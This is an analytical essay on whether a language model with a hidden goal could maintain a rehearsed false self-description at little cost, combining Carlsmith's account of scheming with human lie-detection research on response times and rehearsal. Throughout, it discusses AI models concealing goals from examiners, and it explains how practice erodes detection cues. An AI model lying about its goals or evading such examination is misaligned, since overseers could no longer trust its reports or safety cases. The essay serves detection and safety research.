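# Whether a rehearsed, fixed false self-description becomes nearly costless to maintain

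## Why lying is thought to be costly, and why a memorized story might not be

A self-description is what a person or an AI system says about its own identity, goals or motives. The people who decide whether a language model is fit for use would like to rely on its self-description, perhaps in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. But the model might have a hidden goal, one that it pursues and does not state when asked. One reply, from the psychology of lying, is that lying takes more mental work than telling the truth, so a liar under questioning will sooner or later slow down or slip. The objection is that a liar who has settled on one story and practised it has hardly any work left to do.

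Suppose a company runs a shopping assistant built on a language model, and training has unintentionally given the model the aim of steering buyers towards one supplier. When an examiner asks the model what it wants, it answers that it wants to find each customer the best product for the money. The answer is false, and the model has given it many thousands of times in nearly the same words. It is a rehearsed story, meaning a false account that the speaker recalls rather than makes up on the spot. Does repeating it take the model any extra effort, and if so, can the examiner detect any of that effort?

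### The argument from cost

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined whether an AI might perform well in training as a way of gaining power later, which he calls scheming. He put the chance at roughly 25% for a goal-directed, somewhat-better-than-human model that developers train by standard methods. He takes some comfort from the fact that a schemer has to do reasoning that other models can skip. More generally, a liar has to invent details and keep them consistent, while an honest speaker can rely on what actually happened. An innocent person asked about the night of a murder can simply recall it, but the murderer has to make up an evening and then avoid contradicting it. Carlsmith expects this difference to matter most when mental resources are scarce, as under time pressure. In his own experience, the deceptive roles in the party game werewolf are much harder to play, because the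 player has to work out how an honest villager would reason while pursuing a different aim.

Written out as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. An honest speaker answers by consulting something that already exists (a memory, a motive), and this keeps the answers consistent at little effort.
2. A liar has nothing of the kind behind the false account, so the liar has to produce the content, check it for consistency and keep the truth out of it.
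3. This work draws on limited resources, so enough questioning will slow the liar down or produce slips.
4. An examiner can observe the delays and the slips.
5. So a speaker who gets through long and varied questioning quickly and without contradiction is probably honest.

The picture of the honest speaker works best for events. An innocent suspect can recall a real evening, but "I want to help customers" doesn't describe a particular event to remember. Lying about goals therefore requires filling in fewer details, and an honest speaker gets less help from memory. *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* (Walczyk, Igou and colleagues, 2013) counts the need to produce a new opinion, judgement or attitude among the things that make truth telling hard, and an honest answer about one's motives can easily require that.

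*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives a further reason for doubt in the case of language models. Suppose a model is told to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and to reply only that it has done so. If it answers "7" when later asked for the number, we can't conclude that it had chosen 7 earlier, because the later question has changed the text from which the model computes its answer. An honest model might likewise form its account of its goals only when asked. If so, it is composing its answer just as a lying model would, and premise 1 is much weaker.

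Even for people, lying is not always harder than telling the truth. Vrij, Mann and colleagues (2007), in *Increasing Cognitive Load to Facilitate Lie Detection*, gave six reasons why lying takes effort, but added that it takes more effort than honesty only to the extent that those reasons apply. The liar has to care about being believed, and has to recall the truth easily and clearly, since otherwise there is little to suppress. *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful than Truth-Telling?* points out that some truths are hard to tell, such as those a dying patient has to hear, and that omissions are easier to produce than some other forms of deceit. The shopping assistant could simply leave the supplier out of its answer. Neequaye (2023), in *A Metatheoretical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection*, examined seven standard justifications for the idea that lying is more demanding,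 and judged their theoretical fitness to be variable and unknown.

Carlsmith also describes the opposing view, which he calls the "scheming is easy" story. On this view, a schemer only has to notice that it will serve its goals better by avoiding modification now and getting power later, and that behaving well in training helps it do both. A sophisticated model will be able to tell real opportunities from traps without much trouble, and human supervision will be weak enough that sabotage goes unnoticed. Where supervision is stronger, the model can refrain from sabotage. Carlsmith finds the first part plausible but doubts the rest, at least for models only somewhat better than humans. For a heavily monitored model, he argues, deciding that now is really the moment to escape is like deciding to attempt a coup in a surveillance state whose police keep trying to trick you into one.

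Carlsmith's reply is good, but it mostly addresses a different kind of deception. He compares two spies on the Manhattan Project, one who sabotages the work and one who only pretends to be loyal. The pretender has the easier job because he can act just like a loyal employee. Maintaining a false self-description, taken alone, is like the pretender's job. Most of the costs that Carlsmith thinks are substantial come from what a schemer does besides talking about itself. He also grants that human deceivers often succeed, especially when they are much more sophisticated than their audience. That leaves the examiner with the general point about details and consistency, which rehearsal directly challenges.

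### The liar's jobs

"Lying is hard" bundles together several kinds of work, and practice need not affect them all in the same way. The lists in Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, in *Outsmarting the Liars*, and Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, overlap heavily. With the decision to lie added from Walczyk and colleagues, they come to six jobs:

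- Invent content. The account has to be plausible, has to fit everything the listener knows or might find out, and should not hand over new leads.
- Hold back the truth, which often comes to mind automatically when the question arrives, whereas the lie takes a deliberate act.
- Remember what one said, and to whom.
- Answer unscripted questions, meaning questions that the preparation did not cover. (Scripted questions are those it did cover.)
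- Watch the listener for signs of disbelief, and one's own manner for signs of guilt.
- Decide when to lie. *Telling Lies* puts this first in order: the liar has to decide not to assert the truth before looking for something else to assert.

Laboratory tasks often measure only some of these. In *Psychopathic Traits and Their Relationship with the Cognitive Costs and Compulsive Nature*, offenders were told when to answer truthfully and when to lie, and had no listener to convince, so they didn't have to decide to lie or put on an act. There was still a clear lie effect (the extra time or errors when lying rather than telling the truth in the same task), which leaves the pull of the truth and the construction of the lie as possible sources. A lie effect from such a task is therefore a poor guide to the total effort of lying in a real interrogation.

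The difficulties of lying probably matter in different proportions for a language model than for a person. A model can easily recall what it said earlier when the whole conversation is in its input, and *AI Deception* (2025) argues that long inputs and added memory make a model better able to keep a false narrative consistent. A model that answers in text also has no facial expressions to control. Longer thinking may even be linked to honesty in models, rather than to lying. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) tested models on moral dilemmas in which honesty had drawbacks of varying size. It found that models were more honest when they generated reasoning tokens (text that a model produces as working before its final answer), and that their honesty increased with the length of the reasoning. On that evidence, a long pause for thought is a bad reason to suspect a model of lying, even if it might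 be a reason to suspect a person.

### The objection, and a formula for it

A liar who rehearses invents the story once and afterwards mostly recalls it. Walczyk and colleagues describe this change in their model of how people answer questions deceptively. When someone lies unprepared, the question activates the truth, and the person decides to lie and then constructs a lie that suits the situation. After rehearsal, "deciding to lie" becomes "remember to lie", with the question as the memory cue, and construction becomes recall with some tweaking to fit the occasion. Walczyk and colleagues expect both to take less effort than lying on the spot. They also complain that few studies of load-based lie detection had included a rehearsal condition, a gap that matters because the liars these methods are meant to catch are likely to prepare. *Learning to Lie* reports general agreement that lying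 takes extra mental effort, but less agreement on whether practice can reduce it.

The extra cost of lying over honesty, averaged per question, then looks like this:

extra cost per question = q·c(recall) + (1 − q)·c(new answer) + c(deciding and holding back) + F/N

q is the share of questions that have scripted answers, F is the one-time cost of learning the story, and N is the number of questions asked while the story is in use. Each c is the extra cost of that piece of work compared with answering the same question honestly. To the extent that the liar still watches the listener, that cost is counted with deciding and holding back.

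Suppose, using invented numbers, that recalling an answer takes 1 unit of effort, making up a new one takes 10, deciding and holding back together take 2, and learning the story takes 200. If nine in ten questions are scripted and there are only 20 questions, the liar uses 0.9 + 1 + 2 + 10 = 13.9 units per question. Improvising every answer would take 12, so rehearsing takes more effort than it saves. Over 2,000 questions, the effort of learning falls to 0.1 units per question and the total to 4. With these numbers, rehearsal starts to save effort at about 25 questions. In general, the threshold is F divided by the product of q and the difference in effort between a new answer and a recalled one. When a model tells a story to millions of users, N is so large that F/N is practically zero.

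That still doesn't bring the total to zero. If the examiner cuts the scripted share to half, the liar with 2,000 questions uses 7.6 units instead of 4. Even if every question is scripted, 3 units remain, 2 of them for deciding and holding back. So for the lie to become nearly costless, as the strong form of the objection claims, there must be a long run of questions, q close to 1, and very little truth to hold back.

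The examiner has considerable control over q. Vrij and colleagues stress that planning helps a liar only if the liar foresaw the questions. They describe an experiment in which pairs of people had time to prepare and then claimed to have had lunch together, some of them falsely. Comparing the partners' answers to the expected questions distinguished liars from truth tellers no better than chance. Comparing their answers to unexpected questions about seating, and their sketches of the restaurant, correctly classified up to 80% of the lying and truthful pairs. A sketch of the layout can't test a false statement of goals, though, and it is much less obvious what equivalent request could.

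The formula is a simplification in at least two ways. First, its terms are not independent, because each improvised answer must agree with the script and must then be remembered too. Second, c(recall) can be negative. Walczyk and colleagues report that students took longer to recall their real standardized test scores than to lie about them. *The Effect of Telling Lies on Belief in the Truth* cites work in which people told a prepared lie faster than the truth, by which point they had memorized the lie as a script.

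### Free for the liar, or free of signs

"Nearly costless" can mean that the lie takes the liar almost no effort, or that the liar shows no signs an examiner could use. People confuse the two, but a lie can take little effort and still show such signs, or take a lot of effort and show none.

A lie that takes little effort can still be detectable. If practised liars answer faster than honest people do, their speed is itself a sign, and Walczyk and colleagues hoped to find such signs of rehearsal in eye movements and brain activity as well as in timing. Lies that take more effort can also go unnoticed. Vrij and colleagues put people's average accuracy at telling truths from lies at 54%, close to chance, and they blame faint and unreliable cues, partly because honest people under suspicion also get nervous and think hard. For the shopping assistant, the effort of lying would be whatever extra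 computation the false answer takes, and the examiner wants to know whether any of it shows in the words, the timing or the model's internals. Premise 4 fails only if the lie leaves no signs, and a practised lie could take little effort and still leave some.

### Three kinds of false statement

How much truth the speaker has to hold back depends on what kind of false statement the rehearsed story has become. The assistant's answer about helping customers could be any of three kinds.

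The model's denial could be a guarded lie, which is a false statement made by a speaker who knows the truth and withholds it. In that case, the model represents its own preference for the supplier but denies having one because a true answer would lead to retraining. This is the case that fits the dictionary definition in *When deception becomes easy*, an untrue statement "with intent to deceive".

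The false answer could be a trained reflex, which the speaker produces without drawing on any belief about whether it is true. Suppose that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on chosen examples, which changes its weights) repeatedly paired questions about aims with this one sentence. The model now responds to those questions with the sentence, and the supplier plays no part in producing it. Shkolnikov compares this to a person instructed to read out a misleading script when a certain situation comes up. The listener may well be deceived, but the strategy came from the script.

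The speaker could also have come to believe the false statement, so that it is no longer a lie. In that case, the model represents its own aims as serving customers, and that representation is wrong. A human example is a man who was fired, told everyone for years that he had resigned, and now remembers resigning.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Hallucination to Scheming* that the same false health claim could come from a gap in the model's knowledge, from training that rewarded agreement with the user, or from an objective that the user's false belief serves. They reserve "strategic deception" for cases with evidence that the system has an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and selects its output on that basis. Oddly, they place false claims about a system's own objectives only in that category, which leaves out models that recite a false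 account of their goals by reflex, though such models seem entirely possible. Shkolnikov suggests telling the cases apart by checking whether the model's preference for the false answer changes with how much it would gain by misleading the listener. With the shopping assistant, an examiner would vary how much the model would lose by answering truthfully and see whether it stops denying. The denial should not change if it is a reflex or a sincere belief.

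The formula also works out differently for the three kinds of statement. The third term has to stay above zero only for the guarded lie, because only that speaker has a truth to hold back. A reflex takes almost no effort on scripted questions but gives the speaker nothing to work from on unscripted ones. A sincere believer can answer unscripted questions too, working from the false belief much as an honest person works from a true one. Rehearsal might also turn one kind of statement into another. Carlsmith raises a similar possibility in a footnote: a schemer could store the conclusion that it should do well in training, and training might then fix that conclusion in place and remove the goal that first led to it. If the same happened to a false self-description, it would take little effort to maintain because the speaker would no longer have anything to hide.

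## How practice changes the speed and accuracy of lies

In theory, rehearsal makes it easier for a liar to find the false answer and hold back the true one. Psychologists have tested this by timing people's lies and counting their errors before and after practice. Most of the lies in these experiments are single key presses, which can be timed precisely, but it is somewhat unclear how much they have in common with a false account of one's own goals.

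### Two tasks and the usual gap

The task that researchers use most is the Sheffield lie test. The version in *Learning to Lie* goes like this:

1. The participant truthfully answers 72 yes-or-no questions about the day so far, such as whether they drank water or greeted a police officer. The experimenter now knows the true answers.
2. A question appears on a screen, with the labels YES and NO at the sides. Both labels are blue or both are yellow. One colour means "answer truthfully" and the other means "lie".
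3. The participant presses one of two keys. The computer records the time taken and whether the answer was the one that the colour called for.
4. Now and then the screen shows only the word "yes" or "no", and the participant has to press the matching key whatever the colour. These catch trials stop people from turning the task into a mechanical swap of keys.

The lie effect for response times is the average time for correct lies minus the average time for correct honest answers. For accuracy, it is the percentage of honest trials answered correctly minus the percentage of lie trials answered correctly. Every question appears in both colours, so each person's lies are compared with their own honest answers to the same questions.

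The differentiation-of-deception task usually has people lie about one set of items and tell the truth about another. Hu, Chen and Fu (2012), in *A Repeated Lie Becomes a Truth*, used a version that keeps the items the same and changes the instruction. Each participant saw their own full name, birth date and hometown, along with a name, a date and a town that meant nothing to them. In the honest block, they pressed "self" for their own details and "other" for the rest. In the deceptive block, they did the reverse, pretending to be someone else to hide their real identity. Each item appeared 15 times per block, with 30 catch trials mixed in. Because the instruction stays the same throughout a block, participants don't have to read a cue on each trial or keep switching between lying and telling the truth.

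Before any practice, people take longer to lie than to answer honestly. *Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) pooled 114 studies that used computer-timed tasks, with 3,307 participants. In the 90 studies with usable averages, lies took an average of 115 milliseconds longer than honest answers. The gap was 180 milliseconds for the Sheffield test and 106 for differentiation of deception. The standardized difference, d, which is the average gap divided by how much the gap varies from person to person, was 1.26, or 1.05 after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If the gaps follow a bell curve, a d of 1.05 means that about 85% of people are slower when they lie.

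This is a large effect by the standards of psychology, and none of the 114 studies found honest answers to be significantly slower than lies. But the effect depends heavily on the setting. Two older meta-analyses of interviews, where researchers often used stopwatches, found almost no difference in response time. In the 17 studies that told participants how the test worked or how to beat it, Suchotzki and colleagues found a d of only 0.13, which was not significantly different from zero. About half of those studies used a task that is probably easier to fake than the two described here. Even so, the delay is a weak basis for catching liars who have had time to prepare, because it disappears once they know about it.

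Suchotzki and colleagues found no link between the number of trials in an experiment and the size of the lie effect. If people got better at lying just by doing the task, the effect should be smaller in longer experiments. But Suchotzki and colleagues caution that failing to find a link isn't evidence that none exists, and very few of the studies they analyzed had participants lie more often than they told the truth.

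### Practice without improvement

Two experiments from 2005 seemed to show that practice does not reduce the extra difficulty of lying. Johnson, Barnhardt and Zhu (2005), in *Differential effects of practice on the executive processes*, had participants memorize words and later respond to them truthfully or deceptively. In one condition participants consistently told the truth, in another they consistently lied, and in another the lies came at random. According to Hu and colleagues' summary, lies became faster with practice, but the difference between lies and honest answers remained. Johnson and colleagues thought it unlikely that even thousands of practice trials would remove the extra difficulty entirely.

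Vendemia, Buzan and Green spread their experiment over three sessions. Participants read statements about themselves and responded truthfully or deceptively depending on the colour of the text, with lies required on half the trials. The difference in response times between lies and truths did not change with practice. However, *Learning to Lie* points out that the difference in errors shrank, so even this study is only partial evidence against a practice effect.

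*Learning to Lie* attributes both results to the mix of lies and honest answers. Johnson and colleagues gave each participant honest and deceptive blocks in random order, so an honest block may have undone what the participant gained from the block of lies before it. Vendemia and colleagues had people lie on exactly half the trials, so they practiced telling the truth as much as lying. If practice speeds up both kinds of answer equally, subtracting one time from the other doesn't show the improvement.

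*Learning to Lie* provides some support for this explanation. Its control group lied on half of its trials throughout. On the questions used to measure the lie effect, that group's effect was 148 milliseconds at the start, 145 during 540 further trials, and 171 at the end, so a lot of evenly mixed practice didn't reduce it. This doesn't prove that one-sided practice would have worked for Johnson's or Vendemia's participants, but their results provide little evidence about someone who tells the same lie every time and never alternates it with the truth.

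Hu and colleagues offer two other reasons why they found more improvement than Johnson and colleagues did. The more convincing one is that their participants were trying to get faster, whereas Johnson's merely repeated the task. The other is that people have already practised by lying often in daily life, but that must have been just as true of Johnson's participants in 2005.

"Practice" means different things in different experiments. *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects* observes that deception researchers usually study it by changing the proportion of lies or by giving participants special instructions. Neither method is quite the same as rehearsing a story until one knows it.

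### Lying three times in four

In *When deception becomes easy* (2011), Verschuere and co-workers varied the proportion of lies in a Sheffield test. One group lied on 75% of trials, another on 25%, and a control group on half. Lying was easier for people who lied often and harder for people who mostly told the truth. But the experimenters measured the lie effect only while the proportions were unequal, so they couldn't tell whether the change lasted.

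*Learning to Lie* added a measurement before and another after, both with an even mix. It began with 45 students and dropped three for poor accuracy, which left 14 in each group. The experimenters divided the 72 questions into two sets. The balanced questions called for lies half the time in every phase and every group. The practised questions carried the manipulation: during training, the frequent-lie group always lied about them and the frequent-truth group always answered them honestly. Controls did both equally often. These were the lie effects, in milliseconds:

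| Group | Balanced questions: before | During training | After | Practised questions: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent-lie | 222 | 53 | 180 | 111 | 24 |
| Control | 148 | 145 | 171 | 226 | 131 |
| Frequent-truth | 163 | 239 | 127 | 189 | 269 |

During training, the frequent-lie group's lie effect on the balanced questions fell from 222 to 53 milliseconds. It rose back to 180 once the even mix returned, and the three groups no longer differed significantly. The frequent-lie group's error gap on these questions also fell during training, from 4.6 percentage points to 0.6, and then rose to 4.8 afterwards.

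The drop in the lie effect vanishes as soon as the mix of lies and honest answers changes, so it looks more like a product of the mix than a skill. One possible explanation is that people answer more slowly when they have just switched tasks. If we ignore the catch trials, a lie in the frequent-lie group follows an honest answer only one time in four, while an honest answer follows a lie three times in four. Suppose that each switch adds s milliseconds. Switching then adds s/4 to the average lie and 3s/4 to the average honest answer, which reduces the lie effect by s/2. In the frequent-truth group, it increases the lie effect by s/2. The two groups should therefore differ from the controls by equal amounts in opposite directions. They nearly did during training, when the lie effect was 53 milliseconds in the frequent-lie group and 239 in the frequent-truth group, with a midpoint of 146, and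 145 in the controls.

With 14 people per group, a match that close is partly luck. It also doesn't single out switching as the cause. *Learning to Lie* mentions two other explanations that would produce much the same pattern: people are slower to make a response that they rarely have to make, and they may lose sight of an instruction that seldom applies. Longer pauses between questions could help separate the explanations, because they give people time to prepare for a switch but also to lose sight of their instruction. According to work that Suchotzki and colleagues cite, the lie effect as a whole isn't just a switching cost. The temporary drop during training, however, may mostly reflect switching.

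Based on its frequent-truth group, *Learning to Lie* suggests adding many questions with checkable answers to an interrogation, so that the suspect gets used to answering honestly and finds the crucial lie harder. The meta-analysis by Suchotzki and colleagues doesn't support this. The lie effect was smaller in studies with mostly honest trials (d = 1.18) than in studies with an even mix (d = 1.44). Suchotzki and colleagues suspect this is because participants in the mostly honest studies were more often urged to lie convincingly, which was associated with smaller effects.

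### Did the practised lies stay easy?

The practised questions are closer to a rehearsed story, because the frequent-lie group gave the same false answer to each of them throughout training. After training, all three groups both lied and told the truth about these questions again. The lie effect was now 24 milliseconds for the frequent-lie group, 131 for controls and 269 for the frequent-truth group, and this steady rise across the groups was statistically significant. *Learning to Lie* interprets the result as an enduring benefit of practising specific lies.

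The evidence is weaker than it looks from those three numbers. The groups already differed at baseline, and the test of whether the differences between them had grown since then was not significant (p = 0.11). The frequent-lie group's lie effect fell by 87 milliseconds, from 111 to 24, but the control group's fell by 95, from 226 to 131, without any special practice in lying. The groups changed differently over time mainly because the frequent-truth group's lie effect rose by 80 milliseconds.

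The control group also gives an idea of how noisy the measurements are. These participants received the same treatment on the practised and balanced questions, so their lie effects should have been about the same on both sets. Instead, they were 226 and 148 milliseconds before training and 131 and 171 after it. Individuals also varied widely. The figure of 24 milliseconds had a standard deviation of 296, so with 14 people its 95% interval runs from roughly −147 to 195.

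The error rates are slightly stronger evidence that practice helps. On the practised questions, the frequent-lie group's error gap went from 4.2 percentage points to −0.6, so by the end these participants were marginally more accurate when lying. The gap went from 4.4 to 1.2 in the controls and from 0.0 to 4.0 in the frequent-truth group, and here the change over time did differ significantly between groups. But again, much of the contrast comes from the frequent-truth group, which for some reason started with no gap.

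If the questions came up equally often, each participant in the frequent-lie group told each practised lie only six times during training. A suspect who has been through several interviews may well have told the central lie more times than that.

### A practised false identity

Hu and colleagues tested far more repetition. All 48 participants first did the self-or-other task both honestly and deceptively, then joined one of three groups of 16. Controls spent 15 minutes on an unrelated visual task. The researchers showed the instruction group their own response times and errors, told them that slower and less accurate answers could give away their deception, and asked them to try to lie faster and make fewer mistakes. The training group received the same feedback and instruction, then practised for 360 trials. A quarter of those were catch trials, so each person told 270 practice lies, or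 45 for each of the six items. Everyone then did the original task again.

In the training group, the gap between lies and honest answers fell from 109 milliseconds to 16. In the instruction group it fell from 112 to 63, and in the control group it didn't change significantly. After training, lies took 521 milliseconds on average and honest answers 505, which was no longer a statistically significant difference. The paper describes this as eliminating the gap. With 16 people, a 95% interval around the remaining 16 milliseconds runs from about −7 to 39, so a small gap could easily have remained. But most of the original gap was gone, and the trained liars don't seem to have closed it by slowing their honest answers, which were about as fast as the instruction group's.

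About half of that reduction didn't require practice. The gap shrank by 93 milliseconds in the training group and by 49 milliseconds in the instruction group, just because the instruction group knew what the experimenters were measuring and tried to hide it. Hu and colleagues think the wish to improve is necessary, because their earlier work found that repetition alone did little. Someone who has told a lie hundreds of times without trying to answer quickly might therefore gain less than the trained participants.

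Accuracy didn't improve. Participants got about 96% of honest answers and 93% of lies right, and neither training nor instruction detectably changed that difference. The paper attributes this to scores that were already near the maximum. Practice nearly eliminated the delay in lying, but this experiment can't show whether it also eliminated the errors.

Over the whole experiment, people took 111 milliseconds longer to deny their own details than to acknowledge them, but only 40 milliseconds longer to claim a stranger's details than to disown them. Most of the extra time therefore came from denying a familiar truth, and less of it from asserting something false. Hu and colleagues suggest that participants needed training because they had associated these details with themselves all their lives, whereas instruction alone had been enough for people to fake a test about a recently committed mock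 crime. If they are right, a motive that someone formed last month should be easier to deny than their own name.

Hu and colleagues summarise a 2009 study by Walczyk and co-workers in which people who had time to prepare and practise their lies before a lie-detection test gave them faster than people gave unprepared lies. The result compares lies with other lies, so it doesn't show how close the practised lies came to the speed of truthful answers.

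Practice can make liars much faster at giving the answers they have practised. The evidence comes mainly from Hu and colleagues. *Learning to Lie* points in the same direction, but its results on practised questions would be weak evidence on their own. There is no good evidence of a lasting benefit on other questions. Hu and colleagues tested only the six items that people had trained on, so their experiment can't show any transfer. In *Learning to Lie*, the frequent-lie group finished at 180 milliseconds on the balanced questions, close to the controls' 171.

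Even that is a fairly gentle test of transfer, because the participants had already seen the balanced questions many times and lied about them half the time. Lying about a new question should be harder still. But the groups were small enough that the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, and *Learning to Lie* leaves open that several days of training might carry over to other questions. For now, the safest assumption is that practice makes scripted answers easier and leaves other answers about as hard as before.

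### Can a key press stand for a self-description?

Suppose a human shop assistant secretly favours one supplier, like the AI shopping assistant, and an examiner asks, "Do you favour any supplier?" The true answer comes to mind, but the shop assistant has to say no. The Sheffield test creates much the same conflict, and the key press is a reasonable way to measure it. Hu and colleagues' task is even closer to the shop assistant's situation because its participants were lying about who they were. If people can learn to deny their own names with almost no delay, they can presumably learn to deny favouring a supplier.

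But the false answer to a yes-or-no question is just the other answer, so nobody has to think it up, make it fit with earlier answers or remember it afterwards. *Learning to Lie* also acknowledges that its participants had nothing to gain or lose, and that some may not have been sure of the truth about trivial things, such as whether they had bought a newspaper. The experiments therefore provide a good deal of evidence about holding back the truth but very little about making up new answers.

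Brennan and Hutchison (2025), in *Reaction Time as an Actual and a Perceived Cue to Deception*, used a task somewhat closer to ordinary speech. Participants answered questions such as "What is your dream car?" aloud, in a word or two, while remembering a pattern of dots. A cue before each question indicated whether to lie. In the first experiment, with 75 students, lies took 181 milliseconds longer to begin than honest answers when the pattern was easy and 353 milliseconds longer when it was hard. In the second, with 155 students, the gap was about 450 milliseconds with either pattern. These delays are mostly well above the Sheffield average, as one would expect if people need time to come up with a false answer, but the procedures differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

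The two experiments did not vary preparation and were designed to prevent it. In the second, the computer hid the end of each question until the participant's last key press, so that nobody could start composing a lie early. The questions had also moved from an experimenter's voice to a screen, so either change could explain the larger gap. Both experiments measured improvised lies, with no rehearsed ones for comparison.

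Another problem with treating a key press as a self-description is that laboratory participants both lie and tell the truth about the same question within minutes, while a person with a cover story tells only the lie. An examiner therefore can't compare the speed of the lie with that of the person's honest answer to the same question, and people vary so much in speed that someone else's honest answer is a poor substitute. Suchotzki and colleagues favour comparisons within one person for this reason, but they note that a real suspect can't be expected to lie and tell the truth on command. Even within one person, the difference in response times doesn't show which answer changed speed. In *Learning to Lie*, a small lie effect on the practised questions could mean that the lies had become faster, or that the truth had become slower after so many false answers.

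People may lie faster than they tell the truth once they have a whole false story to tell. In an experiment in Foerster's (2019) dissertation on dishonesty, participants had a false alibi to cover what they had done on a mission. Fradera, writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that they answered questions about the mission more slowly when telling the truth than when lying. The alibi may have weakened their memory of what really happened, or it may have become the first thing that came to mind. Mapala, Warmelink and Linkenauger (2017) also found that participants answered faster on the questions they had to lie about, while a control group with nothing to hide answered all the questions equally quickly.

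## What rehearsal does to whole stories and to the liar's own belief

A person with a cover story needs a set of answers that fit together, and has to find the right one for whatever the questioner asks. Only a few experiments have had people prepare such a story. These experiments are messier than the button-press studies, but the task is closer to maintaining a false account of one's motives.

### A memorized holiday

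In 2003, Ganis, Kosslyn and co-workers scanned people's brains while they lied about their own experiences, either from a memorized story or by making up a lie on the spot. According to Morgan, LeSage and Kosslyn (2009) in *Types of deception revealed by individual differences in cognitive abilities*, the two kinds of lie activated different brain areas. One area, the anterior cingulate, was consistently active only during the spontaneous lies. It is also very active when people have to ignore an obvious answer and give a less obvious one, so people may have less trouble suppressing the truth when they tell a memorized lie. That inference is tentative, because the area could be active for other reasons.

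Morgan and colleagues took the same kinds of lie out of the scanner and timed them. The procedure was roughly this:

1. The participant writes a page about their most memorable holiday and another about their most memorable work experience.
2. About a week later, an investigator phones and asks the participant to invent a different version of one of the two, such as a trip they had considered but never took. She coaches them to include the details that her questions will need, without revealing the questions.
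3. The participant memorizes a transcript of the invented version before going to sleep, and recites it in the laboratory the next day.
4. The participant answers 11 spoken questions about each event, first with lies and later truthfully, in one word each. Lies about one event have to come from the transcript. For the other event, the participant has to make up lies on the spot that still make sense.

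Participants believed that an observer was watching their faces, and that they would gain $4 each time they fooled the observer and lose $4 each time they didn't. The average times before they began to answer, in milliseconds, were:

| | Lie | Truth | Lie minus truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event with a memorized false version | 1,345 | 1,523 | −178 |
| Event with lies made up on the spot | 1,667 | 1,599 | 68 |

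People told the memorized lies faster than the truth. The difference wasn't quite significant (p = 0.08), and with 34 people its 95% interval runs from roughly −380 to 25 milliseconds. Memorized lies may therefore not be faster than honest answers, but they are unlikely to be much slower. In 1985, Greene, O'Hair and co-workers had also found that prepared lies came faster than the truth and that unprepared lies took about as long.

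Morgan and colleagues suggest that participants could access the lie more easily because they had rehearsed it more intensively than the truth. Their averages suggest that memorization sped up the lie rather than slowing down the truth. Lies were 322 milliseconds faster when people had memorized them. Memorizing a false holiday does not seem to have made the real one harder to recall, since true answers about that event were slightly faster than true answers about the other event, at 1,523 milliseconds against 1,599. But participants had also gone over both true events just before the test, which a liar with an old cover story has no reason to do.

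The experiment favored the liars. The person who wrote the questions also helped write the lie and made sure it covered them, so the liars had a scripted answer to nearly every question. Morgan and colleagues also dropped five of the original 39 participants for making too many errors, which included departing from the memorized answers. The times therefore come from people who had a good script and could stick to it.

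The unprepared lies took only 68 milliseconds longer than the truth, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is puzzling, because people had to think of a plausible false answer each time. Morgan and colleagues offer a few possible reasons, including that people were tired by the time they reached the truthful questions, which always came last. But tiredness can't explain the contrast between the two kinds of lie, because the order was the same for both.

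### What each kind of lie draws on

Morgan and colleagues also gave everyone nine short tests of attention, working memory, reasoning and reaction speed. If memorized and spontaneous lies depend on different abilities, different tests should predict who is slow to tell them. For memorized lies, the best predictor was speed at mentally rotating shapes. For spontaneous lies, it was the number of errors on a vigilance test, and two working-memory tests and a "filtering" test also contributed. In the filtering test, people report how many copies of a digit they see while ignoring which digit it is. As the researchers had predicted from the brain scans, this test mattered only for spontaneous lies.

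This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The nine tests produced 18 scores, and a procedure that keeps adding whichever score improves the fit will find some predictors among 18 candidates and 34 people even if there is little to find. Morgan and colleagues then showed that each set of scores predicted its own kind of lie better than the other set did, but they had selected each set for that purpose from the same data. The filtering result is also odd, because people who were slower at filtering had a smaller delay when they lied. One would expect someone who struggles to ignore an obvious answer to struggle more with holding back the truth.

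Reciting a lie and inventing one are different activities, so it is still quite plausible that the two kinds of lie work differently. In a second experiment, Morgan and colleagues had people tell unprepared lies about themselves or about President George W. Bush, and again found a different set of predictors for each. If that result holds up, a lie about one's own character might not behave like a lie about last summer's holiday. Nobody in the second experiment memorized anything, so the evidence on memorized stories is all about events.

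### Three minutes with the questions

Most people who expect an interrogation don't get a coach and a night's sleep to prepare. In *Eye Movements and Other Cognitive Cues to Rehearsed and Unrehearsed Deception*, Walczyk, Griffith and colleagues (2013) gave liars three minutes to prepare. The 138 students came to a pretend job interview. When the interviewer left her office, they searched her desk and stole $5 from an envelope. They then answered 36 recorded questions in another room, as quickly as they could, while keeping eye contact with an experimenter.

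One group told the truth throughout. The unrehearsed liars had to lie on nine questions about the theft and answer the rest honestly. The rehearsed liars had the same task, but first saw those nine questions on paper and had three minutes to prepare. These are the averages for questions that needed more than a yes or no:

| | Truth tellers (44) | Unrehearsed liars (47) | Rehearsed liars (47) |
|---|---|---|---|
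| Time on theft questions (ms) | 638 | 881 | 767 |
| Time on general questions, which everyone answered honestly (ms) | 670 | 634 | 715 |
| Difference between the two (ms) | −32 | 247 | 52 |
| Words per answer on theft questions | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

Subtracting each person's time on the general questions corrects for some people being slower than others. After this correction, unrehearsed liars were 279 milliseconds slower than truth tellers, and rehearsed liars were only 84 milliseconds slower. Three minutes of preparation removed about 70% of the delay. The remaining 84 milliseconds could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from about −40 to 205 milliseconds.

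But a good part of that improvement comes from the correction. On the theft questions, the rehearsed liars were only 114 milliseconds faster than the unrehearsed ones, which wasn't a significant difference. The other 81 milliseconds come from the rehearsed liars being slower on the general questions. Perhaps that group contained slower people, in which case the correction is right. But keeping a prepared story in mind may also slow down honest answers, in which case the correction hides a drawback of rehearsal. When Walczyk and colleagues instead used honest answers about the interview as the baseline, the groups didn't differ significantly.

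On yes-or-no questions, where a liar has no answer to invent, the three groups took about equally long whether or not anyone had prepared.

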